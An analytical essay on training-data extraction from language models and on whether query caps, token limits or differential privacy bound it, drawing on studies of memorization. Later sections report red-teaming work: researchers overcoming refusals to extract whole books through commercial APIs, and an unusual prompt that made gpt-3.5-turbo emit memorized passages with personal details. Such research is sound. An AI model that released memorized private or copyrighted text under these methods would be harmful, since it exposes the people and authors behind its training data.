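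The network's design doesn't limit how much one training record can change a logit. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) notes that raw logits are theoretically unbounded, which implies infinite sensitivity. A provider could clip them to a range such as −10 to 10. One record could then shift a logit by at most 20, but the bound on privacy loss would still be 40 per token at T = 1. Clipping becomes useful when a method also averages over many models or documents, so that each has little influence on the result.

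Studying the training process doesn't help much either. Training makes a long series of small updates to the weights, each computed from a batch of text. Without Alice's message, one update is different, and every later update starts from slightly different weights. Some simple models have a convex loss function, shaped like a bowl. Training them with or without the message ends near the same lowest point, and theorists can bound the distance between the two results. Neural networks' loss functions aren't convex, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) states that tight bounds on the sensitivity of predictions exist only for restricted learners such as convex ones, and that calculating sensitivity exactly is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

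In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) compared two models at each of two sizes, 1 and 8 billion parameters. One model of each size trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with added book passages, biographies and test questions. They inserted each item a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, a single insertion was enough to raise accuracy on three sets of test questions.

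But such experiments can't establish Δ. The effect of a passage depended on the rest of the training run. Models memorized the same passage better when trained on 100 billion tokens than on 500 billion, and larger models memorized it from fewer copies. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model didn't memorize them, but inserting them only in the last quarter made more of them extractable than usual. The two training sets also weren't neighbours in the sense of differential privacy, since one contained about 818,000 extra sequences. Even a perfect comparison would give the shift for only one record in one training set. The largest shift found so far is therefore a lower limit on Δ, but a privacy guarantee needs an upper limit.

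### Memorization removes the randomness

Even with all tokens kept, sampling is a poor substitute for noise. The hospital's Laplace noise has the same scale whether the count is 3 or 3,000, and whoever the patients are. The amount of randomness in a model's answer depends on the training data. If many continuations are plausible, the answer varies. If the model has memorized one continuation, that continuation has a probability near 1 and hardly any randomness is left. **The randomness disappears exactly where a private record needs it.**

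Suppose a training document contains a ten-digit phone number, and the model produces one digit at a time. A model trained without the number could produce it only by chance, with a probability of one in 10¹⁰. If a model trained on the document gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99, it produces the number about 90% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 9 billion, and its natural logarithm, the privacy loss, is about 23 for a single short answer. That answer would reveal the number to someone who didn't know it, and an observer who did know it, and thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the document was in the training data, would now be more than 99.9% sure that it was.

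Raising the temperature gives only limited protection. At T = 2, the probability of each correct digit falls from 0.99 to about 0.77 if the other nine digits are equally likely. The model then produces the full number about 7% of the time, which is still about 700 million times as often as random guessing would. The higher temperature also makes the model's ordinary text worse.

The same effect appears in real models trained on published books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* on Meta's Llama 1 30B. With top-k sampling at temperature 1 and k = 40, the model had a 35% chance of producing the exact 50-token continuation. That is about 98% per token, and an attacker would need fewer than three attempts on average. (Many copies of the novel are online, so this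 measures memorization and not the effect of one record.) When they extracted a *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, they started from its first few words and used no random sampling.

Even a query budget of one request guarantees nothing, because the first answer may contain a whole training record. Most answers do not, and no single document is likely to make a noticeable difference to a reply about the capital of France. An infinite ε means that there is no guarantee, not that a leak has happened. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) calls every algorithm ∞-differentially private by definition. Infinity is the only value of ε that a provider could defend for an ordinary model. *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* (2022) likewise assumes that a model trained without differential privacy has no guarantee of its own when outsiders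 query it.

### What counts as one record

Even if a provider proved a finite ε, it would still have to specify whose information the guarantee protects. The privacy unit is whatever the guarantee treats as one record. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* that most work on language models uses a single sequence of text as the unit. Such a guarantee hides whether the training data included a particular email, but it may not protect the email's author, who could have written hundreds.

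Group privacy describes what happens to the guarantee when information appears in several records. Suppose Alice's phone number is in m documents. Removing them one at a time changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε per step, so removing all of them changes it by at most e^(mε). The ε for the phone number is therefore mε. The slack grows faster, from δ to

δ × (e^(mε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

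With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each document, the guarantee for 100 documents together has ε = 10 and δ of about 0.21.

The number of records per person varies widely. Chua and colleagues worked with emails from Enron, an American energy company, and treated each sender as one unit. The median sender had 2 emails in the training data, the average was 13.2 and the maximum was 5,049. At ε = 0.1 per email, the basic formula gives an ε of 0.2 for the median sender and about 505 for the most prolific one, so people who contribute more emails get less protection.

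Treating everything one person wrote as a single record fixes this inequality, and there are ways to train models with noise at that level. But this approach doesn't cover what others write about that person. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob mentions it to Charlie. If a company deletes every message Alice sent, Bob's message to Charlie still contains her secret. The paper also describes an email in which an Enron employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She didn't work at Enron, so a unit based on senders treats her number as part of her husband's data.

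The formula mε treats information as less private when more people have written about it. This is often right, since a line that appears on a million websites is not secret, but a large group can also share a secret. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies. Some 300 journalists discussed them for about a year before publication. Had a model trained on those journalists' emails with ε = 0.1 per person, the bound for their shared secret would have been 30, which allows a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³. A company credit card number known to a hundred employees raises the same problem.

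Removing duplicates from the training data would reduce m for copied passages, such as an email quoted in twenty replies, but not for a fact restated in different words. Wei and colleagues trained models on varied paraphrases of biographies instead of exact copies, and the models still revealed personal details. Given only a person's name, the larger model was more accurate after training on many paraphrases than on the same number of exact copies. To count m correctly, a provider would have to recognize every way of stating every private fact, and a privacy ledger was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

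### Measuring the loss after the answer

One reply to all this is to charge for what each answer actually revealed instead of for the worst case, as in the filters that Taylor and colleagues studied. There is a respectable theory behind such measurements. Ligett, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy First*, defined ex-post privacy loss as the largest log ratio of the probabilities of the output that actually occurred, taken over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. Once the output is known, this number limits how far an observer's beliefs can move, just as ε does. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, narrowed it to one dataset D and one person's record z, building on an idea from *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017). The ex-post per-instance loss of an output o is

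| ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D without z) = o] ) |.

In the example of Alice's scan at temperature 1, it is 0.92 if the model answers "Friday", 0.51 for "Monday" and 0.41 for "Tuesday".

Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, computed this kind of loss in real models for documents supplied in the prompt. To measure how much an answer depended on a phrase, they deleted the phrase, recomputed the probability of each token in the answer, and added up the absolute differences in log probability. This separates the document's influence on the answer from what the model already knew. If a model still gives John Doe's address when the prompt no longer contains it, the address must have come from its training.

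The method needs the full output probabilities and doesn't work for greedy decoding. Top-k and top-p sampling can cause errors unless the same tokens survive the cutoff with and without the phrase. Applying the method to training data is harder than quickly deleting a phrase from a prompt, because the provider would have to train another model without each record it wanted to check. Approximations would bring back the uncertainty that the measurement was meant to remove.

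Measuring the privacy loss of past answers, even perfectly, does not limit the loss from the next one. The figure of 0.51 for "Monday" applies to one prompt, one output and one record. The same customer might next send the opening words of the document that contains the phone number, and that answer would have a loss of 23. This is why Vinod and colleagues distinguish ex-post guarantees from ex-ante guarantees, which a provider can calculate before the system runs. A query budget needs ex-ante guarantees because the provider has to decide whether an answer fits the budget before giving it. Measurements are useful for auditing, because a large one proves that something leaked.

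Withholding answers whose measured privacy loss is too high can itself reveal training data, because the decision to withhold depends on that data. If the model refuses to complete one phone number but completes a thousand invented ones, an attacker can tell which number is real.

The measured loss can itself be private information, as Redberg and Wang show with a noisy count. Suppose the hospital's true count is 120, and it publishes 121.3 after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4. Carol has diabetes but isn't a patient there, and the hospital tells her that the privacy loss for her record is 0.05. She knows that adding her would raise the count by exactly 1, so the formula for Gaussian noise leaves only two possible counts, 120 and 121.6. Because the count must be a whole number, she learns that it is 120 despite the noise.

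*Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) therefore treats the reported ε as part of the output and counts what it reveals as part of the loss. A provider that deducted measured losses from each customer's budget and displayed the remaining balance would reveal those losses with every answer. The paper also notes that nobody knows whether the post-processing rule still holds for one common version of ex-post privacy, which allows a slack δ. Without that rule, the privacy accounting might not cover an attacker who combines several answers.

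## Repeated attempts to extract the same passage

Suppose an attacker keeps sending a model the opening lines of a private email, hoping for the right continuation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is small, the attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for even odds.

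| Chance per attempt (p) | Attempts for even odds | Attempts for a 95% chance | Chance of success within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | practically 100% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 693,000 | about 3 million | 1% |

A cap of 10,000 requests does nothing for the first two passages and protects the third fairly well.

### Turning the chance per attempt into a budget

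A provider could use the same law in reverse. It would choose the highest chance of extraction it is willing to accept, P, and solve for the number of attempts:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

If each request has a probability p = 10⁻⁶ of extracting the passage, keeping the total chance of success to P = 1% allows about 10,050 requests, which would be a reason to set the budget at 10,000. That budget has to cover all the attacker's requests, across every day and every key they control. An attacker who sends 10,000 requests a day for 100 days has a 63% chance of success. With p = 0.01, the same 1% limit allows a single request.

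This resembles the basic composition rule because, for small p, the chance of success grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as the total ε does. But someone has to measure p, whereas noise guarantees ε in advance. Each measurement holds for one passage, one prompt and one decoding rule, and the provider needs the largest p among all the passages it wants to protect, including those it never tested.

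Attackers may also change their prompt after each failure. Liu and colleagues prove that if p* is the highest chance of success any single request can have, changing prompts can't raise the overall chance of success above 1 − (1 − p*)ⁿ, the value given by the repetition law. The chance that all n attempts fail is the product of each attempt's chance of failing given the earlier failures, and every factor is at least 1 − p*. The proof is sound, but it helps a provider only if p* is the true maximum.

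### Measuring the chance per attempt

Researchers used to test for extraction mostly with one greedy request per passage, which gives a yes or a no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this with a measure that includes the number of attempts. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts, each starting from the passage's own opening, produce the exact continuation at least once with probability p or more. (The p in this name is the overall chance of success, not the chance per attempt.)

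Someone with access to the model can calculate the chance of extracting a passage within n attempts without making n requests. They compute the probability of each correct token in one pass, multiply these probabilities to get the chance per attempt, and apply the repetition law. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same measure to models that fill in a passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right.

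Greedy decoding can miss a passage that sampling extracts easily. In one example from Pythia 12B, an open model, greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose the wrong one, and the output never returned to the passage. With top-k sampling (k = 40), the model produced the whole continuation in 16.2% of attempts, or about one in six.

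Hayes and colleagues then tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails on the smaller Pythia 2.8B. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them. With sampling, the share rose with the number of attempts until it levelled off at 9.04%. Few of these matches were luck. After 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the training passages had a 90% chance of being reproduced, compared with 0.3% of emails the model hadn't trained on.

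They suggest that a provider could use rate limiting to keep n below the number of attempts an attacker needs. With fewer than ten attempts per passage, very few passages were almost certain to leak. Even when a 50% chance of leaking counted as extraction, sampling needed more than 17 attempts per passage to extract as many passages as greedy decoding.

That makes a cap look more effective than it is. If the API lets customers set the temperature to zero, an attacker can get the 1.3% that is extractable by greedy decoding with one request per passage. The cap can protect only the other 7.7% or so, which attackers extract through sampling.

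### A security level in bits

The results above depend on one decoding rule. Liu and colleagues wanted a measure that covers any settings an attacker might choose. They modeled it on cryptography, where b bits of security mean that an attack takes about 2ᵇ operations. They call an API (l, b)-inextractable for a set of protected texts if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ requests, on average, to obtain any run of l tokens from those texts.

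If p* is the highest chance per attempt for any protected run, then

b = −log₂ p*.

The protected passage most likely to be reproduced determines b for the whole collection. If greedy decoding reproduces a protected run, b is 0. If the highest chance of reproducing any protected run is 10⁻⁶, b is about 20.

Since 2ᵇ is the average number of requests needed to extract a passage, a query budget has to stay well below it. To keep the chance of extracting a given passage under 1% with 10,000 requests (about 2¹³), the provider needs b to be about 20.

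An attacker who will accept any protected passage has better odds. With M protected passages, the chance that one request produces any of them is at most M × 2⁻ᵇ, so the security level can fall by up to log₂ M bits. With a million passages and b = 40, it may be only about 20 bits.

### The rank-based bound

Liu and colleagues use the ranks of the correct tokens to find p* without testing every combination of temperature and top-k. Let r be a correct token's rank when the model orders its vocabulary from most to least likely. Changing the temperature or removing unlikely tokens doesn't change the order of the tokens that remain. If the correct token is still available, at least r − 1 others are at least as likely, so its probability can't exceed 1/r. An attacker can get close to this limit by keeping only the top r tokens and setting a very high temperature, which makes them almost equally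 likely.

For a run of l tokens, the chance per attempt is therefore at most

1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l.

Suppose the protected text is "Friday at nine sharp", with one token per word, and the attacker prompts the model with the words that precede it.

| Correct token | Probability at temperature 1 | Rank | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| at | 0.3 | 2 | 1/2 |
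| nine | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| sharp | 0.05 | 5 | 1/5 |
| Whole run | 0.0108 | | 1/10 |

At temperature 1, the attacker needs about 93 attempts on average. With the best possible settings for each token, the attacker would need about 10, so b is 3.3. A provider that measured p only at its default settings would overestimate the number of attempts needed by a factor of nine. Real attackers don't know the ranks and couldn't choose the ideal settings for every token, so the bound is conservative in this respect.

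The calculation is less conservative about prompts, because its ranks come from prompting the model with the text that originally preceded the passage, and no theorem rules out a better prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 Enron passages. Prompts optimized over 72 steps barely outperformed the original 50-token opening, and the full preceding text worked best. This result is reassuring, but it comes from an experiment on one small model.

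Their estimator also uses 1/r only for tokens whose probabilities the API reports. For lower-ranked tokens it uses the model's own probability, which is smaller than 1/r, so the estimate can fall short of the true worst case. Although b is carefully measured, it therefore can't replace the guaranteed ε that composition needs.

### Measurements and mitigations

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on open models because they needed control over everything an API might hide. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Enron emails. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on BookSum, a collection of books, and the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

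One test covered about 900,000 overlapping 50-token runs from the Pile's web pages. With top-k sampling at k = 40, the share that an attacker could extract stopped rising at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 attempts per run. Each remaining run contained a correct token outside the top 40, which the model could not output at this setting. A customer who can raise k can reach some of those runs, so the plateau at k = 40 does not show that further attempts are harmless.

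They also compared Llama 3.1 8B with a different language model that had no access to it and saw only the preceding words. That second model would have needed around 1,000 guesses (b of about 10) for many 10-token runs. With access to Llama 3.1 8B, b fell to nearly 0, so one request was often enough. Extraction generally took fewer requests with larger models, and code and books were easier to extract than the other types of training text they compared.

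Repetitive material, such as form emails and standard notices, was especially easy to extract from the fine-tuned model, as was unusual text, whose opening leaves few plausible continuations. Liu and colleagues infer that carelessly removing duplicates could backfire by making the remaining text more distinctive. Some texts outside the training data also had a low b, so a low b shows that the model produces a text easily but doesn't establish that it memorized the text.

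To assess mitigations, they counted how many BookSum passages an attacker could extract within 2³² (about 4.3 billion) expected requests. One organization would need about four years to make that many requests at 2.9 million answers a day, the rate Anthropic's Start tier allows before its spending cap.

| Model and defence | Passages extractable within 2³² expected requests |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% |
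| With instruction tuning and training against verbatim copying | 0.4% |
| The same, with limits on the API | 0.03% |

The instruction tuning came from Tulu 3, a public model, and the training against copying used ParaPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer answers that don't repeat its training text. The main proposed API limit is to return fewer token probabilities. These defences work by lowering p, and each bit gained doubles the number of requests an attacker needs, which is the same protection that halving everyone's query budget would give.

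Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 with differential privacy. This reduced extraction, but a smaller ε didn't reduce it by further orders of magnitude, especially for 10-token runs. The result fits their proof that making records hard to distinguish doesn't by itself bound extraction.

### Most leaks come from a few passages

The protection that a cap on attempts gives a whole training set depends on how p varies between passages. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured this variation on models with public training data. The researchers took the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 training documents, generated ten continuations at temperature 0.7, and checked whether the model reproduced the true next 50 tokens.

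For Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text, 2.15% of the generations did so. If every document had had that same chance, about 19.5% of the documents would have leaked at least once in ten attempts. Only 3.1% did, and those leaked in 6.9 of their ten generations on average. The other models showed the same pattern. (DFM Decoder is a version of Comma with further training, mostly on Danish text.)

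| Model and training text | Generations that leaked | Documents that leaked at least once in ten | Expected if all documents had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 2.15% | 3.1% | 19.5% |
| DFM Decoder, English | 1.93% | 2.9% | 17.7% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 1.04% | 2.5% | 9.9% |
| OLMo 3 32B, mostly web text | 1.28% | 1.8% | 12.1% |

So the leaks come from a few passages with a high p, and a cap on repetition does little to protect them. Cutting Comma's ten attempts to one would reduce the share of leaked documents only from 3.1% to about 2.15%. But the same cap would prevent over half of the leaks from the Danish text, because the documents that leaked did so in only 4.2 of ten generations on average.

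Duplication explains much of the concentration. For Comma, 26 of the 1,000 passages appeared at least ten times in the training data. The model reproduced them in 48.5% of generations, compared with 0.9% for passages that appeared once. Those 26 passages account for nearly 60% of the leaks. Most of the rest came from the 938 passages with a single copy, so removing duplicates wouldn't have prevented every leak.

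Ten attempts are too few to find passages that each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of extracting, so the study is compatible with the Enron results, in which the extraction rate kept rising over many more attempts. A cap on attempts can protect the many passages with a small chance of extraction, but not the few with a large chance, which are extracted in the first request or two.

Barmina and colleagues mainly studied how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They searched the whole training corpus for matches with each generation. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence of the kind found in a phrasebook, fewer than 1% of generations contained a match of 50 tokens or more. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, 9.0% to 13.6% did. With no prompt, 17.7% of Comma's generations and 41.4% of OLMo 3's contained such a match.

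The propensity score for such a comparison is the rate without an attack divided by the sum of the rates with and without one. A score of 0.5 means the attack makes no difference. For these long matches, OLMo 3 without a prompt scored 0.82, while ordinary sentences scored between 0.035 and 0.079 across the models.

Most of the unprompted matches were software licences, code and templates, which are rarely sensitive. But 6.6% of Comma's unprompted generations contained a long match whose first 50 tokens appeared only once in the training data, slightly more than the 5.1% when it was prompted with a document's opening. A provider couldn't count these unprompted requests as attempts to extract a particular passage, because they aren't aimed at one. All the tested models were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so a commercial chat API might leak more or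 less.

### Memorized text that no realistic budget would release

Cooper and colleagues also used their comparison of seen and unseen Wikipedia passages to set a probability threshold for calling a text memorized, based on an acceptable rate of false positives. With 5,000 unseen passages and a rate of 0.1%, a training passage counts as memorized only if its probability is higher than that of the fifth most likely unseen passage. By this test, OLMo 2 32B had memorized 2.64% of the sampled 50-token Wikipedia continuations, after subtracting the expected false positives.

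To test a single book, the researchers compared it with a later book by the same author. They matched *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after the model's training data ended. They removed the newer book's quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", because the model had probably seen those. The probability of the most likely remaining passage in the newer book set the threshold for the older one. This method gives no false-positive rate, since one book isn't a random sample, and the result depends on how alike the two books are.

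For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for four pairs of books lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand requests a second, those attempts would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. This is why Cooper and colleagues' definition of extractable memorization includes a realistic number of queries.

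Judging by the comparison with a later book, the model had memorized 68.5% of the text of *The Da Vinci Code*. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker would have a 95% chance of extracting only 12.3% of the text. A cap at that level keeps more than half of the book out of reach even though the model has memorized it. The 12.3% remains exposed, and protecting much of it would require a far lower cap.

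These estimates assume that the attacker samples at random. An attacker who sees token probabilities can instead use beam search, which extends several partial continuations at once and keeps the most likely ones at each step. Cooper and colleagues note that beam search can extract some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples. A budget derived from the repetition law would protect those passages less well than the law predicts.

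### Near-verbatim copies

An attacker rarely needs an exact copy. If a few small differences are acceptable, the relevant p is the total probability of all acceptable copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* accepts any continuation that differs from the original by at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements.

On each attempt, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of reproducing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly and at least a 71.6% chance of producing a near-verbatim copy. An exact copy would therefore take seven attempts on average, and a near-verbatim copy at most 1.4. In a sample of Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.61% exactly with greedy decoding. Counting passages with at least a one-in-1,000 chance of exact reproduction per attempt raised the rate to 1.42%, and accepting near-verbatim copies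 raised it to 2.57%. The rate stayed close to zero for newer Wikipedia text that the model hadn't seen.

Counting near-verbatim copies makes the most difference where the exact text looks safe. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* passed the one-in-1,000 mark only when near-verbatim copies counted. For about 80% of them, the exact text had a probability of zero under top-k sampling, so the repetition law would put no limit on attempts. Often, only a small detail such as a space after a dash ruled out the exact text. In one such case, the model had at least a 77.7% chance of producing the passage with a one-token difference.

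Measuring this p takes a lot of computation because so many outputs count as near-verbatim copies. Allowing just two replaced tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than 10¹² possibilities. The provider could estimate p by sampling, but it would need about 300 samples per passage to be 95% sure of seeing a near-verbatim copy if p is 0.01, and about 100,000 to estimate a p of 0.001 reliably. The paper's method uses beam search to find the most likely copies and adds up their probabilities, which takes about as much computation as 20 samples. In one test, its total was about 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples.

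Because beam search can miss some copies, the result is a lower bound on p. A lower bound is enough to prove that a passage is at risk, but a provider needs an upper bound to set a safe query budget.

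## Extracting a long text piece by piece

A long text rarely comes out in one answer, because every extra token lowers the probability of an exact match. If each correct token has a probability of 0.9, the chance of matching 100 tokens exactly is about 0.0027%, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Even at 0.99 per token, the chance of getting a 100,000-token book in a single answer is about one in 10⁴³⁶.

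An attacker can instead ask for the book in 50-token pieces. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.99, and the attacker can tell when a piece is wrong and ask again, each piece takes about 1.65 requests on average and all 2,000 pieces take about 3,300. The token probabilities multiply only within a piece, so the total number of requests grows in proportion to the number of pieces.

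Someone who doesn't have the book often can't tell a wrong piece from a right one. But if a model has memorized the text so well that the most likely continuation is nearly always correct, they have little to check, because greedy decoding returns the right piece on the first request.

Each piece also becomes context for the next request, and more context makes memorized text easier to extract. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, passages covering about 12.5% of the book had at least a one-in-1,000 chance of exact reproduction. With 800 tokens of context, the share rose to nearly 80%. The context came from the book itself, so an attacker would benefit as much only if the earlier extracted pieces were accurate.

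To extract the *Harry Potter* book from the same model, they supplied six tokens from its first line. The model generated 50 tokens at a time by beam search. A short program added each piece to the prompt and dropped the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, so the prompt soon contained only text that the model had produced. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, where the program inserted the next chapter heading. The result scored 0.992 against the real book, where 1 is a perfect match.

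Few books can be extracted this way. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open models and found that most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing per attempt covered 43% of *Harry Potter*, but only 0.12% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

### Thirteen books and four commercial models

With an open model, researchers can choose the decoding method and see every probability. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the piece-by-piece approach through commercial APIs, where they could do neither. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they attempted to extract 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the US, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They mostly chose books that Llama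 3.1 70B had memorized well, so the results don't describe a typical book.

The researchers gave each model a few words from the start of a book and asked it to continue. They supplied no other text from the book. If the answer roughly matched the real text, they kept asking for more until the model refused, indicated that the book had ended, or reached a maximum number of requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, until the researchers overcame their safeguards. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue it.

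They measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the output reproduces in long, closely matching passages:

1. A program finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then searches the text on either side in the same way. This gives a series of matching blocks in the same order in both texts.
2. It joins neighbouring blocks separated by at most two words and discards any block shorter than 20 words.
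3. It joins the remaining blocks if at most ten words separate them, then discards any block shorter than 100 words.
4. Recall is the number of matching words in the blocks that remain, divided by the number of words in the book.

The joining steps also require the gaps in the two texts to have similar lengths, and the words in the gaps don't count as matches. A block of 100 words is about 130 to 140 tokens, well above the usual 50-token minimum. The method also misses passages that the model produced out of order, so it probably understates extraction.

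For the first *Harry Potter* book, the best run for each model gave these results:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Recall is slightly lower in the paper's appendix, at 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against reading the results as a ranking.

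Most other attempts recovered much less. Of the 45 runs in the appendix, 34 had a recall of 10% or less. The largest exceptions all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reproduced over 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and 70% of *The Hobbit*. A low recall can still mean a lot of text. For example, the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700 words.

Claude's *Harry Potter* run was expensive mainly because of its input. It produced about 118,000 output tokens but used 29 million input tokens, as one would expect if every request resent all the text so far. If each of n requests adds c tokens to the text, the input totals about cn²/2, which is 28.8 million tokens for 480 requests that add 250 tokens each. A cap on input tokens would therefore restrict this version of the attack more than a cap on output tokens. But an attacker could send only the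 most recent text, as Cooper and colleagues did with a limit of 3,000 tokens.

### How low a cap would have to be

These request counts are small for ordinary API use. Under the limits of Anthropic's Start tier for Claude Fable 5.2, the 480 requests would use 12% of one minute's allowance, and the output would take 71 seconds. A real run would take longer because each request must wait for the previous answer. The tier's $500 monthly spending cap would cover the cost four times. With a cap of 10,000 requests a day, an attacker could extract 20 such books daily.

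Legitimate work can need just as much output. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of research papers written by language models, a model reviewed every paper, using up to 9,000 output tokens per review. Thirteen reviews at that limit would match the output of Claude's *Harry Potter* run.

The copy of *Harry Potter* that Ahmed and colleagues used as a reference has 82,382 words, or about 270 for each of the book's 304 pages. At 1.35 tokens per word, extracting different amounts of it would require the following:

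| Text | Output tokens | Requests at 250 tokens each | Requests at 2,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage of 37 words | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| One page | 365 | 2 | 1 |
| The 3,200 words extracted from GPT-4.1 | 4,300 | 18 | 3 |
| The whole book | 111,000 | 445 | 56 |

A cap on requests does little to limit extraction unless the provider also limits the length of each answer. To keep an attacker from getting the whole book, the provider would need a permanent cap on the attacker's total output, set below 111,000 tokens. A daily cap of 10,000 output tokens would only spread the extraction over 12 days. Even a permanent cap of 100,000 tokens would let the attacker extract 90% of the book. Protecting a single page would require a permanent cap below 365 tokens, which is less than the length of many ordinary answers.

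The length of a work could also matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. A strict query cap might make extracting a novel less straightforward. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that ChatGPT had unlawfully reproduced song lyrics. A cap would not prevent that kind of reproduction, because lyrics fit into a single answer.

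### The limit that a token cap guarantees

If a token cap limits an attacker to B output tokens in total, the attacker can extract at most about B tokens of verbatim training text, because each token of that text takes up about one output token. This guarantee holds whatever the prompts, the decoding rule or the model's memorization. Unlike a budget based on the repetition law, it doesn't require the provider to measure any probabilities.

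The accounting resembles basic composition because the lengths of the answers add up however the attacker divides the requests. The total has to include every key and account the attacker uses, including those on chat apps. Ahmed and colleagues extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through ChatGPT's web app, which they couldn't do reliably through the API.

An attacker can come close to the limit. In Claude's *Harry Potter* run, about 97% of the words in the output were part of long passages that matched the book. A provider therefore can't assume that an attacker will waste most of their token allowance.

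But the guarantee limits only the amount of text, regardless of how sensitive it is. 100,000 tokens could contain most of a novel, about 270 one-page letters, or 10,000 ten-digit phone numbers at one token per digit. Differential privacy would instead limit how much any one letter or phone number could affect the answers. The token limit also doesn't cover private facts that the model paraphrases.

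### Collecting whatever comes out

Earlier attacks on commercial models collected fragments instead of rebuilding a chosen text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, first prompted open models with random snippets from Wikipedia and searched the output for 50-token matches with the training data. Between 0.1% and 1% of the generated tokens belonged to such matches, so an attacker using this method needs roughly 100 to 1,000 output tokens for each memorized one. A token cap therefore keeps the yield far below the guaranteed limit.

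The researchers then tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output matched text in their nine-terabyte collection of web text. An unusual prompt made the model stop responding in its usual chat style and produce training text about 150 times as often. For $200, they extracted over 10,000 different memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The output included personal details of dozens of people.

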